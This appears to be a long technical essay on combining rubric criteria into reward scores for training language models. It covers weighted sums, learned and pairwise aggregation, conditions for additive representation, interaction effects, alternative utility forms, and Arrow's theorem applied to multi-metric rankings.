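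The reported gain differs between versions of the paper. When Scale AI, where the researchers worked, announced the first version, it reported a 28% relative improvement over using no rubric, from 0.2489 to 0.3194 on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The conference version reports an improvement of up to 31%. Both figures compare implicit aggregation with using no rubric, so neither measures its advantage over explicit aggregation.

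There are two reasons to be careful about that lead. The researchers tried only one set of hand-picked weights, and another set might have done better. The wording of the pitfalls may also be a problem. In the explicit formula, pitfalls must be phrased as merits, such as "The response avoids misinformation", but the published instructions for generating rubrics specify pitfalls that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends", with weights of −1 or −2. If any pitfalls kept that wording in the explicit runs, a response would have gained 0.9 points for committing the fault.

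*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes the opposite result for a medical model. After 200 training steps, the model scored 56.19 on the hard subset of HealthBench and 68.30 on HealthBench Professional with explicit aggregation, against 50.50 and 64.07 with implicit aggregation. Its developers still chose implicit aggregation because explicit aggregation also made the answers longer. They suggest that a judge stops raising its overall score once further details no longer change its assessment, whereas a sum keeps rising with every additional criterion met. HealthBench also adds points for every additional criterion met, so explicit aggregation may have scored higher partly because the reward matched the test.

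Implicit aggregation lets the judge use context. The judge can give no credit for warmth when the medical advice is dangerous, or ignore a criterion that turns out not to apply, even if the rubric's writer didn't foresee these cases. It also requires fewer judgements. Grading sixteen responses on an average of 7.5 criteria takes 120 separate verdicts under the explicit method and sixteen scores under the implicit one.

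However, nobody can read off the weights the judge gives the criteria, and replacing the judge with another model may change the trade-offs without anyone noticing. The mark may not follow the stated criteria at all, which has to be tested separately. The scale also has only ten possible marks, so at least two of the sixteen responses in a group must tie, and GRPO can't learn to prefer one tied response to another.

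The LLM Council evaluation uses a design in between. Its judge scores an answer on all of the task's criteria (16 to 77 of them) in one request, with the complete answer in view, but a fixed formula with visible weights still adds up the marks. Scoring the criteria together lets the judge consider context for each mark, though it also makes it easier for one mark to influence the next.

### Learning the combination from people's ratings

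Developers can fit the combining rule to people's overall ratings instead of setting weights by hand or relying on a judge's unexplained verdict. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM-Rubric* for conversations between users and a technical support chatbot. They wrote eight questions about features such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and a ninth about the user's overall satisfaction. The questions were typically answered on a scale from 1 to 4. A language model answered each question separately, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to every possible answer, not just its top one.

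These probabilities form a list $\mathbf{x}$, which goes into a small neural network. The first layer computes

$$\mathbf{z}_1=\sigma\bigl((W_1+W_1^a)[1;\mathbf{x}]\bigr)$$

All judges share the matrix $W_1$, while $W_1^a$ is specific to human judge $a$. After a second layer of the same kind, the network predicts how likely that judge is to give each overall rating. The final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by these probabilities. Because the layers are non-linear, the effect of a good citation can depend on whether the reply was concise. The effect can also differ between judges.

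The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 people gave to artificial conversations. They then tested it on 223 real conversations, each rated by the person who took part in it. The table gives the typical size of the error (root mean squared error) and the correlation with the actual satisfaction ratings.

| Method | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's own overall rating | 0.901 | 0.143 |
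| The same rating, adjusted to each person | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| All nine questions, combined by the network | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| The network, given the person's own answers to the eight questions | 0.289 | 0.717 |

The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so the comparisons matter more than the absolute numbers. Asking about separate features helped a lot. The last row suggests that the remaining error came mostly from the language model's answers about individual features, since the network predicted satisfaction far better when given a person's own answers.

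However, the error and correlation that Hashemi and colleagues report for the artificial conversations are hard to reconcile. The error is 0.396 and the correlation is 0.401. Always guessing the average rating gives an error of 0.82, and a correlation as low as 0.401 over the same ratings would mean an error of at least 0.75. They may have calculated the correlation separately for each person, which would leave out what the network had learned about who rates generously. The correlation is the safer guide for ranking responses.

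People also differed in how they combined the features. With a person's own answers as input, removing the personal matrices lowered the correlation from 0.717 to 0.582. Adjusting only for how each person used the 1-to-4 scale raised it to 0.650. So about half of the loss came from habits in using the scale, and the other half may reflect real differences in what people valued, which a single set of weights can't represent.

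The learned rule is harder to interpret than a list of weights, but developers can test how much a question matters by removing it and retraining. Removing the question on whether citations were present lowered the correlation from 0.350 to 0.075, while removing the one on redundancy barely changed it.

### Comparing two responses before combining

Judges often find it easier to say which of two responses is clearer than to give either one a mark for clarity. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, built their method on such comparisons. A language model first lists the main differences between two responses. Following a general guide to what makes a response good, it then writes weighted criteria for that pair. On each criterion the judge gives a score $v_k$ from −2 (the first response is much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average:

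$$s=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose one reply to the man with the tablets is much more accurate than another ($v=2$, weight 0.5), much colder ($v=-2$, weight 0.2) and equally safe ($v=0$, weight 0.3). The weighted sum is $1.0-0.4=0.6$ in its favour. No response needs an absolute mark, so it doesn't matter whether the judge is strict or lenient. But the rule still adds the weighted scores, so a large enough lead on tone can make up for an error of fact.

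Each pair of responses has its own criteria, so the results may not form a consistent ranking. A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. In training, the researchers avoid resolving such cycles by choosing one response from the group at random and comparing the others with it. This also reduces the comparisons in a group of sixteen from 120 to 15. They then add or subtract a fixed amount for each requirement that a program can check, such as a word limit.

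With a large Qwen3 model as the judge, this method picked the better response 89.4% of the time on average across four benchmarks, compared with 86.1% for a version that scored each response separately. Much of the advantage seems to come from choosing criteria that fit the actual differences between the responses, rather than from the comparison itself. When the model wrote the criteria from the prompt alone, accuracy on one of the benchmarks, RewardBench v2, fell from 90.7% to 86.2%, almost the same as the 86.1% for separate scoring.

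Jia and colleagues also trained the same policy with three different rewards. The policy averaged 68.4 over five tests with an ordinary reward model, 69.4 with separate rubric scoring and 71.3 with pairwise scoring. Most of the gain from the ordinary reward model to pairwise scoring came from JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The EQ-Bench score fell by one point.

### Which method agrees best with experts?

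*RubricsTree* (2026) reports much closer agreement with experts when the judgement is split into separate criteria. Six health experts, including a senior physician, rated responses from personal health assistants. The researchers compared these ratings with scores from a tree of yes-or-no criteria and from a holistic judge that followed general principles already used in industry. The intraclass correlation with the experts' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.876 for the tree and 0.291 for the holistic judge. But the two methods differed in their criteria as well as in how they combined them, so better criteria could account for much of the gap.

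In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined into a score. They used prompts with expert-written criteria from HealthBench and RubricBench. They compared a flat list of criteria with a tree, each with and without RRD's correction for correlated criteria, and measured how often the better of two responses got the higher score.

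| Combining rule | Verdicts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Verdicts by Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Tree | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Flat list with correction | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Tree with correction | 72.53% | 71.33% |

No rule beat the flat list by more than 0.27 points. The tree was more useful for reaching the verdicts than for adding them up. When Qian and colleagues gave the judge each criterion together with the branch headings above it, the judge became 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points better at identifying exactly which criteria a response had failed.

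The four rules may have got different pairs wrong, but their similar accuracy gives a developer little reason to spend time choosing between a list and a tree. All four are forms of weighted averaging, so the experiment didn't test any rule in which the credit for one criterion depends on another.

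## When is it legitimate to add feature scores?

Flat lists and trees both add weighted scores. Adding is legitimate when the totals put every pair of responses in the same order as the people whose preferences matter would. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to decisions with multiple criteria, write this condition as

$$x \succsim y \iff \sum_i v_i(x_i)\;\ge\;\sum_i v_i(y_i)$$

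Here $x_i$ is the level of response $x$ on feature $i$, the symbol $\succsim$ means "at least as good as", and the function $v_i$ turns levels of feature $i$ into points. When such functions exist, the preferences have an *additive representation*.

The functions $v_i$ can be nonlinear. Going from poor to fair accuracy might add five points, while going from fair to good adds only one. This makes the model more flexible than a weighted sum of raw marks, so if no functions $v_i$ fit somebody's preferences, no set of weights will either, and adjusting the weights further won't help.

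### Preferential independence

If two responses have the same level on a feature, as they did on safety in the ibuprofen example, changing that shared level doesn't change how a sum ranks them. Preferences satisfy *mutual preferential independence* if the ranking of two responses never depends on the levels they share, whichever features those are. Preferences can be represented by a sum only if they meet this condition.

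Adding feature scores assumes that when two options are equal on one feature, the value they share doesn't affect which is preferred. It is easy to find preferences that violate this. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, describe a school that marks students out of 100 in mathematics, physics and language, and cares most about science. Among students with 40 in mathematics, the school prefers one with 90 in physics and 60 in language to one with 60 in physics and 90 in language. Among students with 80 in mathematics, it prefers the one with 60 in physics and 90 in language, because a student who is already strong in one science can be weaker in the other. The school's preference between two students therefore depends on the mathematics mark they share.

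The school does satisfy a weaker condition called *weak independence*, which concerns one feature at a time. A higher mark in any one subject is always an improvement, whatever the other two marks are. This condition isn't enough to justify adding the marks.

### Features that vary smoothly

The economist Gérard Debreu proved the central theorem in 1960, and David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky gave an algebraic version in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). An additive representation exists if at least three features each affect some comparison and the preferences form a consistent ranking, satisfy mutual preferential independence and meet some continuity conditions. The representation is unique apart from the choice of a zero for each feature and one unit for all of them.

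The continuity conditions make it possible to construct the points scale. Bouyssou and Pirlot compare this construction to measuring a rod by laying copies of a shorter rod end to end. The unit is a step in accuracy, say from 0.5 to 0.6. An improvement in tone is worth one point if a person would value it exactly as much as that step. A further improvement, starting from the better tone, is worth another point if it again matches the accuracy step, and so on up the scale. Swapping the roles of tone and accuracy gives a scale for accuracy.

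For this to work, a level of tone that exactly balances the accuracy step has to exist, which mathematicians call *solvability*. A finite number of steps must also be able to reach any level. A developer who would accept no gain in warmth, however large, for the slightest loss of safety violates this second condition. (With five yes/no criteria, weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 do express such a strict priority, because each weight exceeds the total of all the smaller ones.)

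With only two features, mutual preferential independence merely requires each feature to have a consistent direction, and that leaves room for rankings that no sum can produce. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, gives an example with three levels of each feature. Here it is with accuracy and tone as the features, ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| | Curt | Neutral | Warm |
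|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Medium accuracy | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| High accuracy | 5 | 8 | 9 |

More accuracy is always better, and so is more warmth. But suppose points existed. Rank 2 is below rank 3 and rank 5 is below rank 6, so

$$v(\text{low})+v(\text{neutral})<v(\text{medium})+v(\text{curt})$$
$$v(\text{high})+v(\text{curt})<v(\text{low})+v(\text{warm})$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides gives

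$$v(\text{high})+v(\text{neutral})<v(\text{medium})+v(\text{warm})$$

The table has these in the opposite order, at 8 and 7. The extra condition for two features rules out such contradictions. The version for exact ties is called the *Thomsen condition*. When three or more features vary smoothly, independence already implies it.

Feature scores can sometimes be added even if some features don't vary smoothly. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that, in a problem with at least three features, solvability on three of them is enough for an additive utility if independence holds, and solvability on two is enough if the Thomsen condition holds as well. A rubric with finely graded marks for accuracy, clarity and tone could therefore include yes/no criteria and still fall under the theorem.

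### Why yes/no criteria are harder

Most rubrics contain only yes/no criteria. A response either cites the correct result or doesn't, so there is no amount of citing that exactly offsets a small gain in clarity. The continuity conditions therefore fail, and the theorem does not apply.

Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that independence alone can't fill the gap. They were working on probability, where the question was whether anyone who ranks events consistently must be using numerical probabilities. The mathematics is the same for a rubric if each event stands for a set of criteria that a response meets. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, lists four comparisons from their counterexample, which has five items. Applied to a rubric with criteria A to E, they are:

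| The better response meets | The worse response meets |
|---|---|
| D | A, C |
| B, C | A, D |
| A, E | C, D |
| A, C, D | B, E |

None of these comparisons looks wrong on its own. They all belong to a complete ranking of the 32 possible sets of criteria, and that ranking satisfies independence. But no weights can reproduce them. Each response on the left is supposed to score higher than the one on its right, so the left-hand column should have the larger total. Both columns contain A, C and D twice and B and E once, so their totals are equal whatever the weights are.

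According to Slinko's survey, independence is sufficient for up to four yes/no criteria when there are no ties, but may not be with five. The failure at five is mild, since weights of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 for A to E produce ties in the four comparisons but reverse nothing in the ranking. With six or more criteria, there are rankings that satisfy independence but that no weights match even this closely.

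Kraft and his colleagues also found the conditions that guarantee a sum can reproduce the ranking. These *cancellation conditions* rule out every set of comparisons that cancels like the four above. Finitely many conditions are enough for a rubric of any given size, but no finite list covers all sizes. Checking only a few comparisons at a time can miss a contradiction. Slinko reports a result by Marston Conder which implies that, for rubrics with ten criteria, some rankings have no additive representation even though every contradiction in them involves at least ten different comparisons.

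### A table that no sum can reproduce

A much simpler failure is likely to matter more in practice. Suppose a developer values four kinds of response like this:

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10 | 7 |
| Inaccurate | 1 | 4 |

Confidence adds three points to an accurate response and subtracts three from an inaccurate one. A sum of feature scores can't represent this because it uses the same value for confidence, $v(\text{confident})-v(\text{hedged})$, in both cases, and that value would have to be positive for accurate responses and negative for inaccurate ones.

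Rescaling the scores doesn't help. Any increasing function, such as a logarithm or a square, leaves 10 above 7 and 4 above 1, so the preference about confidence still differs between the two rows. Replacing addition with another formula doesn't help either if a higher score on any feature always raises the total. Under any such formula, the preference between two responses that differ on only one feature can't depend on the levels they share on the others (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2002). A product of positive scores fails here for the same reason as a sum.

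Compare a second table, for accuracy and tone:

| | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 9 | 3 |
| Inaccurate | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a response scores 9 if it is both accurate and warm, 3 if it is only one of these, and 1 if it is neither. Warmth triples the score whether or not the response is accurate, so it adds six points to an accurate response and only two to an inaccurate one. This apparent interaction disappears when we take logarithms to base 3. The scores become 2, 1 and 0, and accuracy and warmth each add one point. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the responses, so anyone who only wants to rank them can safely use the sum.

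### Rankings and expected rewards

Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the differences between rewards as well as on how the rewards rank responses. It trains a policy to increase its *expected reward*, the average reward of the responses it might give, weighted by their probabilities. Choosing between policies is therefore like choosing between lotteries whose prizes are responses. Taking the logarithm of the reward keeps the ranking of responses the same but can change which policy has the higher expected reward.

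Two scales can rank single responses identically but compare policies differently. Suppose a response scores 9 if it is both accurate and warm, 3 if it is only one of these, and 1 if it is neither. Taking base-3 logarithms changes these scores to 2, 1 and 0, which keeps the responses in the same order. One policy produces all four combinations of accurate or inaccurate and warm or cold equally often. Another produces only accurate, warm responses and inaccurate, cold ones, in equal shares. Both are accurate half the time and warm half the time. On the original scores, the first policy averages $(9+3+3+1)/4=4$ and the second averages $(9+1)/2=5$, but on the logarithms both average 1.

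In the 1960s, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn worked out which preferences over lotteries a sum can represent. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) calls features *additively independent* if a person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each separate feature the same probabilities. For example, if the features are accuracy and warmth, how often they occur together must make no difference to the person. An additive utility function exists exactly when this condition holds. The expected value of a utility function ranks lotteries correctly, and a reward needs to do the same.

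Bacchus and Grove illustrate the gap with health and wealth. Someone assigns 5 to having both, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. This person always prefers more health and more wealth, and the additive values 3, 2, 1 and 0 would give the same ranking. But with the original values, an even chance of both or neither is worth 2.5, while equal chances of all four outcomes are worth 2.

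Suppose one policy is confident when it is right and hedges when it is wrong, and another does the opposite. Both are right half the time and confident half the time. Under the developer's table, the first averages $(10+4)/2=7$ and the second averages $(7+1)/2=4$. An additive reward cannot favour the policy whose confidence matches its accuracy, whatever its weights, because it gives both policies the same average.

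GRPO's advantage calculation removes some differences between scales but not all of them. In a group of four responses with rewards of 9, 3, 3 and 1, the advantages are 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1, so training makes the two middling responses less probable. If the rewards are replaced by their logarithms, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and training doesn't push the middling responses either way. The log-sigmoid sum that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed involves the same choice between a reward and its logarithm. The sum is the logarithm of a product of probabilities, so it ranks responses exactly as the product does, but a policy trained on the product could learn something different.

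Interactions also undermine the common practice of comparing models by their average score on each feature. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, state that an option with higher expected scores on every feature is sure to be better overall if the utility function is additive, or if the features vary independently of one another within each option. A multiplicative function gives no such guarantee when the features don't vary independently. Suppose a third policy's responses are accurate 55% of the time and warm 55% of the time. Every response is at least one of these, but only 10% are both. This policy beats the second policy above on both averages, but its expected value on the 9, 3, 3, 1 table is $0.1\times9+0.9\times3=3.6$, compared with 5 for the second policy.

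### What a weight means

When an additive representation exists and each feature's scores run from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, a feature's weight is the value of moving that feature from its worst level to its best. If a response at its worst on every feature has a value of 0, the weight is also the value of a response with that feature at its best and all the others at their worst, as Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*.

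The weight therefore depends on which levels count as worst and best. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant choosing an office. He would pay about $250 a month to go from an office with no services to one with telephone and fax, and about $100 more for one with every service. If a dollar is worth the same to him throughout, services are worth about $350 across the whole range. Now suppose every office on the list has at least a telephone and fax. The range shrinks, and the weight on services falls to about $100, although his preferences haven't changed.

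Asking him how important services are would miss this, because he might well say "very" in both cases. A panel that rates accuracy as more important than tone has the same problem. If the accuracy scale runs from one trivial slip to none, and the tone scale runs from abusive to kind, tone should probably have the larger weight. A better question would describe the change, such as "How much accuracy would you give up to get from a curt reply to a warm one?"

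Yes/no criteria make this easier, since the worst level is "not met" and the best is "met". The rubric's author can ask how much better meeting the criterion makes a response, everything else being equal. But a single weight works only if the answer is the same for all responses. In the confidence table, the answer is +3 for accurate responses and −3 for inaccurate ones, so no single weight is right for confidence.

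### Forms that replace the sum

Decision theorists have several formulas for preferences that a sum can't represent. In the table, $u_i$ is the score of feature $i$, between 0 and 1, and $k$ and $m$ stand for constants that somebody must choose or estimate. The counts leave out any constants inside $u_i$.

| Form | Formula for the overall score | Constants for $n$ features | Constants for ten yes/no criteria |
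|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $\sum_i k_iu_i$ | $n$ | 10 |
| Multiplicative | $\prod_i(1+k_iu_i)$ | $n$ | 10 |
| Multilinear | $\sum_{S\ne\emptyset}k_S\prod_{i\in S}u_i$ | $2^n-1$ | 1,023 |
| Generalised additive | $\sum_{S\in\mathcal S}u_S(x_S)$ | depends on the groups | 11 with one interacting pair |
| Two-additive Choquet integral | $\sum_i m_iu_i+\sum_{i<j}m_{ij}\min(u_i,u_j)$ | $n(n+1)/2$ | 55 |

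**The multiplicative form** reproduces the 9, 3, 3, 1 table with $k_1=k_2=2$, since $(1+2)(1+2)=9$. It needs no more constants than a sum. But multiplying out the brackets gives each pair of features an interaction of size $k_ik_j$, so accuracy can't multiply the value of tone while safety is simply added on. Bacchus and Grove give the condition behind this form, *mutual utility independence*, which means that preferences over lotteries on any set of features don't depend on the levels at which the other features are fixed. Preferences that satisfy this condition have either a multiplicative or an additive utility function.

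**The multilinear form** has a separate constant for every combination of features. It applies when each single feature is utility independent of the others, even if larger sets aren't. Ha and Haddawy note that analysts usually give up on estimating the constants when there are more than three features, and suspect that many of them assume a sum or a product even when the evidence is against it. With two features the formula is still manageable. If $A$ is 1 for an accurate response and $C$ is 1 for a confident one, the confidence table is

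$$U=4+3A-3C+6AC$$

Strictly speaking, utility independence fails here because the value of confidence, $-3+6A$, changes sign as $A$ varies. Ha and Haddawy add constraints that rule out such sign changes, so a developer has to drop those constraints to represent this table.

**The generalised additive form** keeps the sum but allows some of its terms to depend on several features together. $\mathcal S$ is the list of feature groups, which may overlap, and $x_S$ is a response's levels on the features in group $S$. Grabisch and Labreuche note that this form can represent preferences that break even weak independence. In their example, the better colour of wine depends on whether the main course is meat or fish. A rubric with ten yes/no criteria, of which only two interact, needs three numbers for the pair and one for each of the other eight, so 11 in total, one more than a weighted sum. But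 the number grows quickly with larger groups or finer scales. For example, a pair of five-point scales has 25 combinations.

The terms are hard to interpret when groups of features overlap. Braziunas and Boutilier give an example with one term for features 1 and 2 and another for features 2 and 3. Any amount that depends only on feature 2 can move from one term to the other without changing any total. After such a move, a term that appeared to favour a high level of feature 2 can favour a low level. Developers who use this form should therefore interpret only the total.

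**The two-additive Choquet integral** has an interaction coefficient $m_{ij}$ for each pair of features and none for larger groups. A positive $m_{ij}$ rewards a response for doing well on both features, because the minimum of their scores rises only when the weaker one improves. A negative $m_{ij}$ means that the two features partly substitute for each other. The integral can represent the school's preferences with coefficients of 0.4 for mathematics, 0.3 for physics, 0.2 for language, −0.2 for the mathematics–physics pair and 0.3 for the mathematics–language pair. When both students have 40 in mathematics, the one who is better at physics scores 59 and the one who is better at language scores 56. When both have 80 in mathematics, they score 73 and 80 respectively.

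This formula can't represent the confidence table, because a Choquet integral never falls when a score rises. It also takes the minimum of two different features, which makes sense only if 0.6 on accuracy and 0.6 on tone are equally good on some common scale. Arrow's theorem on voting leaves out comparisons of this kind.

### The case that interactions are common

Philosophers have long doubted that values can simply be added. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole needn't equal the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes *organic unities*. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little or no value, and that mere consciousness doesn't have much either, but that consciousness of a beautiful object is very valuable. He also thought that punishment could combine two bad things, a crime and the criminal's suffering, into a whole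 less bad than the crime alone.

Moore held that each part keeps its own value and that the combination adds a further value, positive or negative. Alternatively, the part itself might change value, so that warmth is good in a right answer and bad in a wrong one. Both descriptions fit the same totals, as in Braziunas and Boutilier's point about overlapping terms, so we couldn't tell from rankings or rewards which is correct.

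Shelly Kagan's article "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) criticises the way philosophers often test whether a factor matters morally, by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975, James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who lets his cousin drown for the same reason. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Kagan objected that one pair of cases can't show this unless a factor that makes a difference anywhere makes the same difference everywhere, as it would if the moral status of an act were a sum of separate contributions. Self-defence suggests that this assumption is false, because killing an attacker and letting an attacker die may be equally permissible even if killing is worse than letting die in other circumstances.

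Rubric writers can make the same mistake. They compare two good answers that differ only in warmth, decide that warmth is worth two points, and give two points to every warm response, including incorrect ones.

These arguments show that additivity shouldn't be assumed, but they rely on selected cases, so they can't show how often interactions occur. Decision analysts disagree about that. Grabisch and Labreuche think that real preferences easily violate full preferential independence, but that outright reversals of a single feature are rare. Bouyssou and Pirlot report a stronger reply from several authors, who say that almost all failures come from a poor choice of features. For example, if someone prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish, replacing the feature "colour of the wine" with "how well the wine suits the dish" removes the need for a more complicated formula.

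The confidence table is a good test of this reply. Replace "confident" with the criterion "appropriately confident", which a response meets if it is accurate and confident or inaccurate and hedged. Let $K$ be 1 when a response meets it. Then

$$U=1+6A+3K$$

gives 10, 7, 4 and 1, exactly as in the table. The sum even works for expected rewards, so a policy trained on it would do better by matching its confidence to its accuracy. On these numbers the reply succeeds.

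It works partly because confidence has equal and opposite values in the two rows, +3 and −3. In medicine, a confident mistake might deserve −5 instead of 1. Appropriate confidence would then be worth 3 points in an accurate response and 9 in an inaccurate one. A sum with a single weight for appropriate confidence would still rank the four kinds of response correctly, but it would give policies the wrong expected rewards. Adding a third criterion, "confidently wrong", with a weight of −6 would correct this. With three criteria, the sum could fit any values for the four kinds of response.

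Shoham (2013), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, shows that any utility function can in principle be written as a sum by redescribing its factors. The number of factors needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes in the best cases, and with the number of outcomes itself in the worst. Ten yes/no features have 1,024 combinations, so a sum might need anywhere from about ten factors to about a thousand. At the upper end of that range, the factors are just a list of every kind of response and its value.

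Redescription also makes the judge's task harder. To decide whether a response is appropriately confident, the judge must first decide whether it is accurate. Under explicit aggregation, it makes that decision twice, in separate verdicts that may disagree. If it correctly marks a confident answer as inaccurate, but then treats the answer as accurate when judging whether the confidence is appropriate, the response gets 4 points instead of 1. This error can't occur if a program records accuracy and confidence separately and looks up the value of the pair in the table.

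## Can features on different scales be ranked together?

Adding scores makes sense only if the size of each difference is meaningful, which often isn't the case. A judge may be sure that one reply is warmer than another without being able to say how much warmer, and a 0.6 for tone may not be comparable to a 0.6 for accuracy. If only the order of the responses on each feature is reliable, an obvious way to combine the orders is by majority vote, ranking one response above another when it does better on most features.

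| Place | Accuracy | Tone | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | B | C |
| 2nd | B | C | A |
| 3rd | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and safety, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on tone and safety. Each of these wins is by two features to one, so majority rule places A above B, B above C and C above A, which no ranking can express. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. A developer who compares two of the responses and then compares the winner with the third will always choose the one left out of the first comparison.

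Unlike the cycles in pairwise rubric scoring, this one arises even though all three comparisons use the same features and the ranking on each feature is consistent.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that majority voting isn't the only rule with this kind of trouble. He was writing about voters, but the proof works for anything that ranks options. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply it to the metrics that rank language models, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply it to words such as "healthy". With at least two features and three responses, no rule meets all of these conditions:

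| Condition | What it requires | What it assumes about features |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | Changing the marks makes no difference if the order on each feature stays the same | The size of a gap means nothing, either within a feature or between features |
| Overall ranking | Every pair gets a verdict, and the verdicts never form a cycle | Overall quality is a single scale with a place for every response |
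| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every combination of rankings | The ranking on one feature doesn't limit the ranking on another |
| Weak Pareto | A response that is better on every feature is better overall | Nothing outside the list can count against a response that leads on everything in it |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how those two compare on each feature | A third response tells us nothing about A and B |
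| Non-dictatorship | No single feature always decides | No feature has absolute priority |

Calling two responses equal whenever the features split two to one can lead to a contradiction. Suppose three responses are ranked, from best to worst, A, B, C on both accuracy and safety, and C, A, B on tone. A and C split the features two to one, so they tie, and so do B and C. If A and B both equal C, they must also equal each other, but A is better than B on all three features.

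Every rule must violate at least one condition. Majority voting fails to give a consistent overall ranking, and averaging each response's ranks violates independence. Always putting the safer response first, and using the other features only to break ties, meets every condition except non-dictatorship, which a developer may be happy to give up.

### How often do rankings conflict?

Gordienko and colleagues looked for conflicts in HELM MMLU, a set of results for 23 language models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They treated the models as candidates and the metrics as voters. The metrics include accuracy, run time and length of output, and lower is better for the last two. On formal logic, three of the models form a cycle.

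| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A vote across the three features counts every gap equally, so GPT-3.5 wins against GPT-4 with leads of 0.08 seconds and 0.17 bytes, even though GPT-4 is 25 percentage points more accurate.

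The researchers found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This overstates how common cycles are, because they searched many combinations of metrics and models and counted a subject if any combination produced a cycle. In a broader test, they paired 83 sets of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics. The majority ranking was consistent in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. But four of the six metrics in that test were slightly different measures of accuracy. With one measure of accuracy plus time and length, the figure was 81%. Cycles were also more common with more candidates. With three metrics, rankings were consistent in 98% of cases for three models and 80% for nine. GRPO often involves even more candidates, with sixteen responses in a group.

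Averaging ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can still reverse the order of two others. On high school world history, Claude 3 Opus came third out of fifteen models and GPT-3.5 came fifth. Gordienko and colleagues then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than any of the fifteen. It ran faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus lost a place on run time while GPT-3.5 kept its place and moved ahead overall. Adding one model caused a reversal like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

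Some patterns of rankings can't produce a cycle. The best known is *single-peakedness*. Rankings are single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged along a line so that each feature has one best point, and candidates get worse on that feature the further they are from that point on either side. For example, replies about ibuprofen might range from blunt to very cautious, with directness best at the blunt end, safety best at the cautious end, and clarity best somewhere between. The clearest reply then beats every more cautious one on clarity and directness, and every blunter one on clarity and safety. With an odd number of features, single-peaked rankings always give a consistent majority ranking.

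Three candidates are quick to test because the one in the middle of the line can't come last on any feature. In the first table, A, B and C each come last on one feature, so none of them can go in the middle and no line will work.

In HELM MMLU, the rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 settings, or about 41%. Overlapping metrics explain much of this, since the share was 99% when all the metrics measured accuracy and 33% when they included time or length. In the OpenML collection, which compares seven classifiers by accuracy, training time and test time, the rankings were not single-peaked on any of the 80 datasets, although half had a consistent majority ranking.

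These percentages come from ranking models by metrics, so they don't measure how often rubrics would produce cycles when ranking responses by criteria. We don't need an experiment for yes/no criteria, because a majority vote among them always agrees with a count of the criteria met, and counts can't form a cycle. Suppose A meets five criteria that B fails, and B meets three that A fails. A wins the vote by five to three, and it also meets two more criteria in total, because the ones that both meet or both fail cancel out. A weighted vote agrees with a weighted sum for the same reason. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a flat list of yes/no criteria, because each criterion sorts responses into at most two tiers. It becomes relevant when features have three or more levels.

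### Giving up a complete ranking

People use words like "healthier" all the time and seem to understand each other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude from this that at least one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem must be wrong for most such words. Someone's health depends on several things, including their heart, their muscles and bones, and their freedom from disease, and one person can be better off in some of these respects and worse off in others. If all of Arrow's conditions applied to "healthier", there would be no acceptable way to combine the respects, and nobody could be healthier overall than anybody else. "Good" is the same kind of word, so if all the conditions applied to it, we couldn't say that one response is better than another.

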